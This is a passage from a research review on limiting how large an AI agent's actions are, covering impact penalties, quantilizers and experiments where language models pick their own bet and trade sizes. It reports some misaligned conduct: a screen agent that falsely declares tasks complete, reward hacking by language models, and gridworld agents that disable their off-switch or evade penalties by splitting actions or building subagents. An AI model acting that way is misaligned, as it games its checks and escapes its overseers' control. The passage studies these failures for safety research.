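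Later experiments also found that a few levels are often enough, though not always just two. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) compared methods on eight control tasks. An agent restricted to the two extremes was best at making a simulated body called Walker walk and run, while an agent that grew from three levels to nine was best on four other tasks. Starting with all nine levels made some training runs fail. *RN-D* (2026) varied the number of levels from 21 to 1,001 and found that performance generally fell as the number increased. In *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), 41 levels gave the best average on a running task but made little difference to standing or walking. The main contrary result is from *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), in which agents learned from recorded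 data and did best overall with 256 levels, the most tested.

These results suggest a possible explanation for why the proxy reward stayed level in the traffic experiment. Finer steps may have given the agent more ways to exploit the proxy but also made any behavior harder to learn, so that the two effects roughly canceled out. The later experiments can't confirm this because they scored agents on the intended reward and had no separate proxy.

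Meanwhile, research on reward hacking has concentrated on the objective. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) again used the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, and trained agents to do well under the worst true reward consistent with the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrected faulty proxies using simulated human preferences between pairs of behaviors. Both methods improved on earlier ones, but neither paper tested tighter limits on what an agent can do.

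Restricting the types of action has helped in at least one case. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a screen-navigation agent that could either click or declare its task complete. It learned to declare the task complete instead of working out the right clicks, and its developers reduced the problem by giving it fewer types of action. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measured reward hacking in five language models and found that it generally rose with task difficulty. Instructions to obey the rules reduced the hacking but did not eliminate it, which is a weakness of limits set by instruction. The study did not vary the size of the models' actions.

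A few experiments have varied limits on size, but for purposes other than studying reward hacking. *MACS* (2025) trained agents to move atoms into stable crystal structures and compared maximum movements of 0.1 and 0.2. The larger limit made training steadier, and the smaller one allowed shorter runs. *CRAX* (2026) varied a cumulative cap on unsafe behavior, which the agent learned to stay within during training. Lowering the cap from 25 to 15 reduced performance much more than raising it to 35 improved performance. Neither experiment compared a proxy with a true reward, so the effect of a lower maximum on reward hacking remains untested in this line of work.

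## Impact penalties and whether they limit size

A penalty on force led some simulated bodies to use intermediate strengths. Impact regularization instead penalizes what an action changes in the world, so one formula can cover a shove, a refund or a deleted file. Designers can't list every side effect an agent should avoid, so they hope a general penalty on change will cover the ones they forgot.

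### A price on changing the world

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals:

reward = r(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here r(s) is the task reward the designers wrote for state s of the world. The baseline b is a state used for comparison, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d gives the distance between s and b, and the weight λ sets the penalty per unit of distance.

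*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why a penalty is preferable to a ban. A rule against irreversible changes would prevent a robot from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the robot breaks eggs when the reward is large but doesn't break a vase to save a few steps. An impact penalty is therefore not a hard limit, because an agent will accept the penalty if it expects enough reward.

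Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. R(b; x) is how easily the agent could get from b to x, on a scale where 0 means it never could and 1 means b and x are the same state. R(s; x) is the same quantity starting from the current state, s.

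Suppose a robot must cross a room of six squares, in two rows of three. It starts at the left end of the bottom row, its goal is at the right end, and a vase stands between them. Going straight takes two moves and breaks the vase, while going around takes four. The robot can occupy five squares while the vase is whole and all six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. It can reach all 11 at the start, but after breaking the vase it can never reach the five with a whole vase. If travel time doesn't count, the deviation is 5/11, or about 0.45. If reaching the goal adds 50 to the reward, each move subtracts 1 and the penalty applies once, going straight earns 48 − 0.45λ and going around earns 46. The robot goes around if λ is above 4.4.

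An older measure depends only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking one vase is the same as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a simulated room made of squares, where the agent had to push a box out of its way. Neither possible push was fully reversible, but only one wedged the box into a corner. The agent took the shorter route and wedged the box under the older measure, but chose the other push under relative reachability.

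Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count goals where relative reachability counts states. Their method is attainable utility preservation (AUP):

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal from then on. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins with the vase whole, and each later step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Doing nothing is then worth 10 and breaking the vase is worth 1, so the penalty is 0.9λ for breaking the vase and zero for going around it.

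Designers don't need to know that vases matter in order to penalize breaking them. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, reasoning that breaking things makes many goals harder to achieve, including the one the designers failed to write down. In one gridworld, five random goals were enough for the penalty to work.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, because doing so preserves abilities the agent would otherwise lose. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also impede changes that people want.

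In principle, measures like these could provide the common unit needed to test the exposure hypothesis across unlike actions, such as paying refunds and closing accounts. How good the unit is depends on the goals or states used to calculate it.

### Choosing the baseline

The starting state is the simplest baseline, but using it penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Agents that used this baseline with relative reachability or AUP took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change.

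An inaction baseline compares the world with what it would be if the agent had never acted. This removes the incentive to interfere but can cause another problem, called offsetting. In a second gridworld, a vase was about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earned a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. Agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

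Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Under this baseline, the agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back.

Offsetting is sometimes desirable, though. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty that accounts for future effects penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. The inaction baseline rewards closing the door but also rewards putting the rescued vase back, so neither approach handles both cases.

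### What the experiments found

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds in 2019. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing. It earned 1 for completing its task and lost 2 on a hidden score if it caused a particular side effect. The AUP agent used 30 random auxiliary goals, a λ of 0.67 and a model of its world for looking ahead.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability, inaction baseline | AUP, stepwise baseline |
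|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase and then letting it break | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The comparison reflects the design choices more than the two measures themselves. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains.

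These worlds had at most dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned reward for building gray patterns or removing red ones, and the side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green patterns, which its reward ignored. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, produced by a neural network that compressed what the agent saw during random exploration into one number.

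On the easiest building task, the AUP agent caused 28% of the side effects of a standard agent. It caused about 75% on the removal task and 63% on a building task with more green cells, where it also earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, AUP caused 39% of the side effects and earned 11% more reward. A simpler penalty on any change from the starting state sometimes prevented more side effects, but an agent using it usually earned nothing on this last task.

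The researchers also varied λ on the easiest task. The last column is the side-effect score divided by the reward, times ten.

| Final λ | Reward | Side effects | Side effects per 10 units of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | – |

A small penalty halved the agent's side effects with almost no loss of reward. Larger penalties mostly made the agent do less, and its side effects per unit of reward went up. At the highest setting, the agent stopped moving.

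In both sets of experiments, the agents chose from a list of moves and could not set how hard to push a crate or how many cells to destroy at once. The results therefore show that an impact penalty can improve choices, but its effect on size has to be worked out from the formulas.

### Penalties that act as a gate

A penalty proportional to size determines whether an agent acts but doesn't limit the size of the action when it does. A fixed penalty per unit of force has the same all-or-nothing effect. If an agent gains 3 from each unit and can use at most 10, it uses all 10 when the penalty λ is 2.9 per unit and does nothing when λ is 3.1.

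Relative reachability and AUP add up differences without squaring them, so they behave like a gate if each difference grows in proportion to the action. Turner and colleagues' gridworlds had an exact threshold. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty equaled the scale term and the AUP reward for finishing was 1 − λ. The agent finished its task with λ at 0.67 but never did with λ above 1.

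With few auxiliary goals, the penalty can also measure size coarsely. Suppose a company has $10,000 and AUP uses five equally valuable auxiliary goals, which are to buy items priced at $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000. A $50 refund and a $2,000 refund each make only the $10,000 item unaffordable, so both receive a penalty of 0.2λ. After the $50 refund, the agent could pay another $1,950 without any further penalty. More goals at more prices would make the penalty follow the amount more closely.

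Some penalties are so broad that nearly every action incurs the maximum. Small actions in a chaotic environment can have large and unpredictable consequences, so Lindner and colleagues expect an agent there either to do nothing or, if λ is low enough to let it act, to cause side effects that are penalized no more than harmless changes. The sushi gridworld is a small example of the second outcome. The older reachability measure was always at its maximum there because the agent could never restore the starting state, and the agent behaved much as if it had no penalty. If every payment by the refund agent incurred the maximum penalty, the penalty would be the same for any amount, and an agent that issued a refund anyway would have no reason to keep it small.

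Lindner and colleagues discuss two possible remedies from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein. One is to describe the world less finely, for example by total demand rather than each customer's behavior. The other is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent, which averages out chaotic differences that the agent had little to do with. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of the second remedy.

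### Splitting and the running total

A penalty that grows faster than an action's size can limit that size. If the agent gains 3 per unit of size and the penalty is half the square of the size, a single action of size 10 gains 30 and incurs a penalty of 50, a net loss of 20. The best single action has size 3 and a net gain of 4.5.

But the agent can do much better by splitting the action. Ten actions of size 1 incur a tenth of the squared penalty of one action of size 10, so together they earn 30 − 5, or 25. In general, if an agent divides a total of A into n equal actions, the total penalty is λA²/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

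| Penalty before applying λ | One action of size 10 | Ten actions of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any action | 1 | 10 |
| The size | 10 | 10 |
| The square of the size | 100 | 10 |
| The increase in the square of the running total | 100 | 100 |

Adding a fixed penalty for each action limits how finely an agent splits a large action. If the fixed penalty is 2, the agent does best to divide the total of 10 into five actions of size 2. But the penalty also discourages small legitimate actions.

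The stepwise baseline lets an agent split a large action into small ones, because it compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. It can also miss effects that take several steps. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent had two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it on the first step carried a penalty of only 1, because an agent that did nothing could still disable it on the second. Comparing with an actual shutdown would have given a penalty of 250. The version of AUP that didn't look ahead disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues solved this by simulating several steps of inaction after each option.

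Finer actions can also raise a penalty. In an earlier version of AUP, which Turner proposed in 2018 on the forum LessWrong under the name TurnTrout, the penalty could grow without limit as actions were divided more finely. Turner later reported a tentative fix. So splitting an action into smaller ones can make a penalty stricter or weaker, even when the smaller actions add up to the same thing.

In the last row of the table, the squared penalty applies to the running total, so the agent gains nothing by splitting an action. The penalty for an action that raises the total from T to T + a is λ((T + a)² − T²). Starting from zero, ten actions of size 1 have penalties of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, before multiplying by λ. These add up to 100, the same as for one action of size 10. An inaction baseline has a similar effect, because the present world is compared with one in which none of the ten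 actions happened.

The running total works like a soft cumulative cap. With the numbers above, the agent stops when its total reaches 3, whether it got there in one action or a hundred. Later actions are penalized more regardless of their merits, so a refund agent might pay the first customers in full and turn away a later one with a better claim. The company would have to raise the allowance with the number of claims or reset the total periodically, and each reset would give the agent another chance to split a large action.

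Offsetting is also a problem. If reversing an action lowers an agent's total impact, the agent can refund a customer, collect a good review and then charge the customer's card again. If reversals don't lower the total, the agent has no such incentive, but it also gets no credit for correcting an overpayment. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* also raises the concern that the inaction and starting-state baselines are dynamically inconsistent, meaning that an agent may make a plan it later prefers to abandon.

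An impact penalty must also cover everything done on the agent's behalf. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* considers a robot that can assemble a second robot. The stepwise penalty on the first robot is zero whenever that robot does nothing, even while the second works toward the same goal.

### Setting the weight

Designers often start with a high penalty weight, λ, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take an agent straight from inaction to unsafe behavior.

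For example, suppose a modest plan gains 2 and has an impact of 1, and a disastrous plan gains 6 and has an impact of 10. With λ above 2, the agent does nothing. With λ between 0.44 and 2, it chooses the modest plan, and with a lower λ it chooses the disaster. Careful tuning would find the middle range. But if the measured impact of the disaster is only 3, the middle range disappears. The agent does nothing when λ is above 2 and chooses the disaster when it is below 2. The method therefore depends on a deviation measure that gives disasters a much higher impact than ordinary plans.

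A measure can record size accurately and still fail this test. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty weight λ eventually makes it shut the plant down, but no value of λ makes it prefer the reaction that produces oxygen. A cap on kilograms of waste would have the same flaw.

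*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts λ while the agent is working. Several overseers score each option, and the penalty adds up how far each overseer's score is from the one they give a conservative default. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the action's loss, α is the loss rate people will accept and η is the step size. With η and α both at 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01, so λ has no net change when one action in ten is a violation.

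They tested this on text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. A language model chose among about five options at a time, with five smaller models as overseers. In one game, violations fell from 21.5% without a penalty to 10.9% with a target of 10%, while the average score fell from 54 to 49. With a target of 15%, violations fell to 12.7% and the score didn't fall.

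This removes much of the guesswork from choosing λ, but it controls how often violations happen, not how large they are. If every violation counts equally, a $50,000 overpayment raises λ no more than a $50 one. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with checks on individual actions.

### When doing nothing is harmful

Impact penalties usually don't penalize inaction, which is reasonable for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a highway. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that if the baseline for a car on a winding road is letting go of the wheel, the car crashes in the baseline, so an agent that spills coffee on the seats isn't penalized for it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to define such a baseline for each task.

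A refund agent that never pays anyone has no measured impact, even though it fails every customer with a valid claim. Like a cap without a floor, an impact penalty does not prevent underpayment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact, not as a standard for judging performance.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language models to do system administration and customer service. When they penalized bad moves but gave no reward for finishing, task success fell to zero in every training run. When they used both, a small model working at a command line committed 0.66 violations per task, compared with 3.71 for a model trained only on results. It also took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not become passive, although both versions rarely completed the tasks. Because the penalty applies to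 listed offenses, such as deleting files destructively, it avoids the problem of measuring impact in general, but designers must again list what the agent must not do.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a milder version of the tradeoff. Language model agents granted favors to one another, some of which harmed an absent team. In cases designed as traps, a penalty on harmful favors cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of all requests that the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

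Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses an extended form of AUP as one of five objectives in a strict order of priority, alongside deference to people and preserving their access to the off-switch. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that an agent should aim, within limits, to increase people's power, which would give it a reason to act even when an impact penalty would favor doing nothing. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much language models will give up to avoid killing animals while pursuing another goal, which is close to measuring the λ that a model already applies.

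### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard an agent optimizes. The agent ranks a set of ordinary actions by its objective and picks at random from the best fraction q. Krakovna and colleagues summarize this as taking an action from the top quantile instead of the single best one.

Suppose a company has records of 10,000 refund decisions by its staff, and the agent repeats one picked at random from the 1,000 that score highest on its objective. The agent is at most ten times as likely as the staff to make any given decision, so its expected harm is at most ten times theirs, even if its objective is badly wrong. In general, if the agent picks from the top fraction q of decisions, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the staff.

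A quantilizer doesn't limit the size of any action. If an employee once refunded $50,000 by mistake and the objective favors large refunds, that decision is among the top 1,000 the agent chooses from, and the agent will repeat it about once in every 1,000 cases. An ordinary optimizer with the same options would repeat it every time, while a $1,000 cap would rule it out. But a quantilizer needs no measure of size, so it applies equally well to canceling orders or closing accounts.

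The protection weakens over long sequences of decisions. If the agent quantilizes each of ten decisions separately, a particular harmful sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was when the staff made the decisions. Quantilizing whole sequences keeps the factor at ten, but the agent can then choose only among sequences that the staff might have produced.

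## Language models that choose how much to bet

The agents in the traffic and insulin simulators practiced their task many times and learned from a reward. A language model asked to name an amount has usually had no such practice. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) studied how such models behave in simulated gambling, and a 2026 revision added models and controls. The paper is the closest thing to a controlled test of what changes when a model sets the size of an action as well as choosing whether to take it.

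### A losing slot machine

Each game starts with $100. In every round, the model either bets or stops, and stopping ends the game. A bet has a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so each dollar bet returns 90 cents on average. A player trying to make money should therefore stop before the first bet. The Kelly rule, a formula for sizing bets, also gives a stake of zero.

Each of six models played 1,600 games with a fixed stake of $10 and 1,600 in which it chose its stake each round, from $5 up to $100, or its remaining balance if that was less. Lee and colleagues wrote 32 versions of the prompt by including or omitting five extra passages, such as one that told the model to maximize its reward and one that gave the chance of winning. A model went bankrupt if it lost its entire balance.

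| Model | Bankrupt, $10 stake | Bankrupt, free stake | Average rounds, $10 stake | Average rounds, free stake | Average free stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $10.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $44.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 | $17.60 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $20.00 |
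| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 | $23.80 |

Free stakes led to more bankruptcies in every model, but the comparison is unfair because free stakes also raised the maximum bet tenfold. With $10 stakes, a model needs at least ten losing bets to go bankrupt, and most models stopped well before their tenth round. With free stakes, a single $100 bet bankrupts a model 70% of the time.

The higher maximum clearly mattered for Gemini. It played fewer rounds when it could set the stake, and 320 of its 769 bankruptcies came from a single large first bet, which a low per-action cap would have prevented. The other models mostly made moderate bets and kept playing. When Claude could set the stake, it bet an average total of $483 per game and lost $52, compared with $51 bet and $5 lost when every bet was $10. In both cases it lost about a tenth of what it bet, as expected from the odds.

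### The same maximum stake

To separate the two changes, Lee and colleagues had three of the models play with a fixed stake of $10, $30, $50 or $70, or choose any stake up to the same amount. With all five extra passages in the prompt, free choice raised the bankruptcy rate by an average of 7.3, 37.3, 22.0 and 45.3 percentage points as the maximum rose from $10 to $70. Each model played only 50 games under each rule, and two of the three differences at $10 could be due to chance. In a larger run with GPT-4o-mini, which played 1,600 games under each rule, free choice raised the rate by 11 to 18 points at the three higher maximums.

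The effect depended heavily on the prompt. Without the extra passages, two of the models never went bankrupt under either rule. Gemini went bankrupt more often with free stakes at two of the maximums and less often at the other two.

The models with free stakes went bankrupt more often because they kept playing, not because they bet more per round. When they could stake up to $70, their average stakes were $21, $26 and $48. The table below covers the three higher maximums, at which these models bet again after a first loss in at least 98% of games.

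| Model | Fixed stake | Bet again after first loss, fixed stake | Bankrupt, fixed stake | Bankrupt, free stake up to the same maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $30 | 33% | 0% | 20% |
| | $50 | 17% | 4% | 26% |
| | $70 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $30 | 85% | 2% | 40% |
| | $50 | 76% | 30% | 56% |
| | $70 | 37% | 2% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $30 | 94% | 12% | 66% |
| | $50 | 96% | 66% | 84% |
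| | $70 | 57% | 20% | 62% |

A fixed stake protected the models only when they stopped betting. When the stake was $50, Gemini nearly always bet again after a loss, and it went bankrupt in 66% of games. When the stake was $70, it quit much more often and went bankrupt in only 20%.

Quitting after the first loss does not explain every row. At $30, Gemini bet again about equally often under both rules, and its average stakes were similar, at $29.60 and $27.20. But its bankruptcy rate was 12% with fixed stakes and 66% with free ones. The games with free stakes presumably lasted longer after the first loss.

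### One freedom at a time

Lee and colleagues then gave LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, one more freedom at a time. The last column shows the average stake multiplied by the average number of rounds.

| Rule | Bankrupt | Average stake | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Total staked per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every stake is $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 | about $70 |
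| The model names one stake for the whole game, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 | about $70 |
| The model can revise the stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 | about $490 |
| The model can revise the stake each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 | about $470 |

Letting the model choose its stake once roughly halved the stake and doubled the number of rounds, so the total amount bet hardly changed. Letting it revise the stake each round multiplied the total by seven. Raising the maximum stake from $70 to $100 made no further difference. The rule with the most bankruptcies also had the smallest average stake.

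The fixed $70 stake was dangerous in itself. A first loss leaves $30, and the next bet puts all of that at risk, so a model that always played two rounds would go bankrupt 49% of the time. LLaMA avoided this by quitting or, in 39% of games, by never starting. Two bets of $31 cannot bankrupt anyone who starts with $100, so if the rules had forced the model to play exactly two rounds, letting it set the stake would probably have made it safer. The freedom to set the stake did harm by changing the model's choice about whether to continue.

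The reason the model continued is less clear. With a fixed $70 stake, a model that has just lost must risk everything it has left or quit. If it can revise the stake, it can make a smaller bet, which may look prudent every time. A prompt that asks for an amount in each round may also encourage the model to bet. Comparing the four rules doesn't separate these explanations. An experiment in which the model could lower its stake but never raise it would show whether the option of a smaller bet is enough to keep it playing.

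The result resembles splitting because many moderate bets add up to a large total. But nothing suggests that the model was trying to get around the cap, which its bets rarely reached.

### Equal amounts wagered

If free stakes cause harm by prolonging play, the difference between the groups should shrink when they are compared at the same total wagered. Lee and colleagues checked this in the games with a $70 maximum by counting how many had ended in bankruptcy before the total wagered passed each of several thresholds. The figures below are for prompts with all five extra passages and exclude games in which the model never bet.

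| Model | Bankrupt by $100 staked, fixed stake | Bankrupt by $100 staked, free stake | Bankrupt by the end, fixed stake | Bankrupt by the end, free stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 6% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3% | 8% | 3% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 26% | 20% | 62% |

The gap fell from 40–53 points to 5–14 points. Free stakes still did worse at all six thresholds the researchers tried, but they chose those thresholds after the runs, and with so few games the individual differences are too small to be reliable.

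Quitting probably explains much of the remaining gap too, so the gap doesn't show that free stakes are riskier per dollar. A game in which the model lost one $70 bet and quit counts as having survived the $100 threshold, although the model never staked $100. A player who stakes the full $100 can go bankrupt at that point only by losing every bet. That happens 49% of the time with two bets of $70 and $30, but only 17% of the time with five bets of $20. If the fixed-stake models had wagered as much as the free-stake models, they should have gone bankrupt at least as often.

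By the same figures, if a cumulative cap had ended each game once the model had staked $100, and the model had played the same way until then, GPT-4.1-mini would have gone bankrupt in 8% of its free-stake games instead of 56%. The $70 per-action cap did much less, because the model could keep making moderate bets indefinitely.

These games are also evidence against the exposure hypothesis. Both groups started with $100 and could lose all of it, yet the models that set their own stakes did so more often. But models in both groups could decide when to stop, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model sets only the size of the bet and someone else decides whether to continue.

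### Chasing losses and setting goals

Loss chasing, one of the diagnostic criteria for gambling disorder, means continuing to gamble, often for higher stakes, to win back lost money. In the 2025 version of the study, the four models raised their stakes only 7% to 10% of the time after losses, compared with 14.5% after wins, rising to 22% after five wins in a row. But they kept playing after 76% to 80% of losing streaks, so they chased losses more by continuing to play than by raising their bets.

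The 2026 version instead measures each stake as a share of the remaining balance. This can make a bettor who always stakes the same amount look like a loss chaser, because a $20 stake is 20% of a $100 balance but 25% of the $80 left after losing it.

A second task, called investment choice, let the models pick the kind of bet as well. They could take a 10% chance of nine times their money, a 25% chance of 3.6 times or a 50% chance of 1.8 times, or leave with what they had. In the version for the two open models, each risky option lost 10% on average, so these options differed only in how much their results varied.

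Here the maximum stake mattered most. When the stake was fixed, raising it from $10 to $70 increased the bankruptcy rate from 5.8% to 46.5% across the six models. Letting the models choose their stakes mainly made the games longer, without sharply increasing bankruptcies. The finding that revising the stake matters more than its maximum therefore comes from the slot machine, where models often declined large fixed stakes, and may not hold where models accept such stakes.

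Some prompts in this task told the model to set its own target balance. This raised the bankruptcy rate by an average of 24.5 percentage points in the four commercial models and by 2 points in the two open ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Models often raised their targets during play. An unmet target also gave them a reason to keep betting, as when Claude, down to $66, wrote "I need to gain $34 or more."

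In the slot machine game, telling the models the payout and the chance of winning helped only slightly. Telling them that the game loses money on average, and that stopping at once is best, helped more. When the models could choose their own bets, up to $70, this instruction cut Gemini's bankruptcies from 32% to 2% and Gemma's from 15% to zero. LLaMA still went bankrupt in 47% of its games, down from 82%.

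### What is known about newer models

All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and no one appears to have repeated the comparison of fixed and free stakes on the leading models. Better arithmetic might lead newer models to stop betting at once, but *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models (2026)* gives some reason not to assume that they gamble less. In its gambling task, which used fixed amounts, GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o in trials that involved only losses, and GPT-4o gambled more often than GPT-4.

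In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) let GPT-4.1 choose its stakes at a slot machine and varied its role. As a rich person with $10,000 and instructions to preserve it, the model played 1.1 rounds on average. As a poor person with $50 and instructions to take calculated risks, it played an average of 37.4 rounds and bet an average of $6.74. The roles differed in both money and instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and it had no fixed-stake group. It did, however, find large differences in how long the model played even when its bets were small.

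*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on flying a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing. The models rated the danger and then picked from a short list of more or less cautious actions. Five of the six kept the same order of caution across all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Newer models can differ consistently in how cautious they are, so a replication would need to cover several of them. *KellyBench* (2026) lets newer models set their own stakes over a long series of bets, but it tests their forecasting and money management rather than the effect of letting them choose the stake.

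## Language model agents that trade with their own position sizes

Every bet in the slot-machine experiment lost money on average, so the best stake was always zero. In a financial market, a trader can pick a bet that makes money on average and still go broke by staking too much on it. Trading records can help show whether an agent lost money because of its picks or its stakes.

### Why a good bet can ruin a trader

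Suppose a trader repeatedly makes an even-money bet, which either doubles the stake or loses it, and wins 60% of the time. If the trader stakes a fraction f of their capital each time, a win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, the growth rate per bet is

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

The derivative is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.2. Capital therefore grows fastest when the trader stakes 20% of it each time. This is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. The table shows how $1,000 changes over 100 bets, of which the trader wins exactly 60.

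| Share of capital staked | Growth rate per bet | Capital after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | $2,400 |
| 10% | 1.5% | $4,500 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $7,490 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $783 |
| 60% | −8.5% | $0.21 |

With a stake of 40%, a win followed by a loss turns $1,000 into $1,400 and then $840, and winning 60% of the time doesn't quite make up for this. Yet each bet at that stake gains 8% of capital on average. Average capital across a huge number of traders would grow to about $2.2 million, because a lucky few would win enormous sums while most lost money. An agent that maximized only its average profit would therefore stake everything on every favorable bet, much as the simulated bodies used full force.

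The rule also depends on knowing the odds. A trader who thinks the chance of winning is 70% when it is 60% will stake 40% and slowly lose money on a good bet. Staking a quarter of the calculated amount, or 10%, would still give three quarters of the best possible growth rate. Traders often use such a fraction for this reason.

### Good picks and oversized bets

A loss doesn't show whether a trader picked badly or bet too much. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov criticize trading profit as a measure of forecasting because profit depends on timing, position size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy.

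*Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026), from the investment firm Elm Wealth, describes a test that better separates choosing a trade from sizing it. Four models received front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* one day early, with any mention of market moves removed. They then bet on US stocks and government bonds, and could borrow money to do so. Each game covered 15 trading days and started with $1 million, and the models were told to act like a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor.

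Claude and ChatGPT guessed the direction of markets about as well as five professional traders had. But the four models' average bets on stocks ranged from 7 to 12 times their wealth. At 12 times, a 9% move in the wrong direction would wipe out all of a model's wealth, and US stocks have moved by more than that on seven days since 2000. Grok roughly broke even, and Elm Wealth calculated that Grok would have finished with $1.27 million if it had cut every bet by 60%. All four models used the Kelly rule correctly when they bet on a biased coin, but they didn't apply it to stocks and bonds.

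Elm Wealth then told more capable versions of the models to read the firm's own book on sizing investments before they played.

| Model | Correct picks, before and after | Average stock bet, before and after | Final wealth, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
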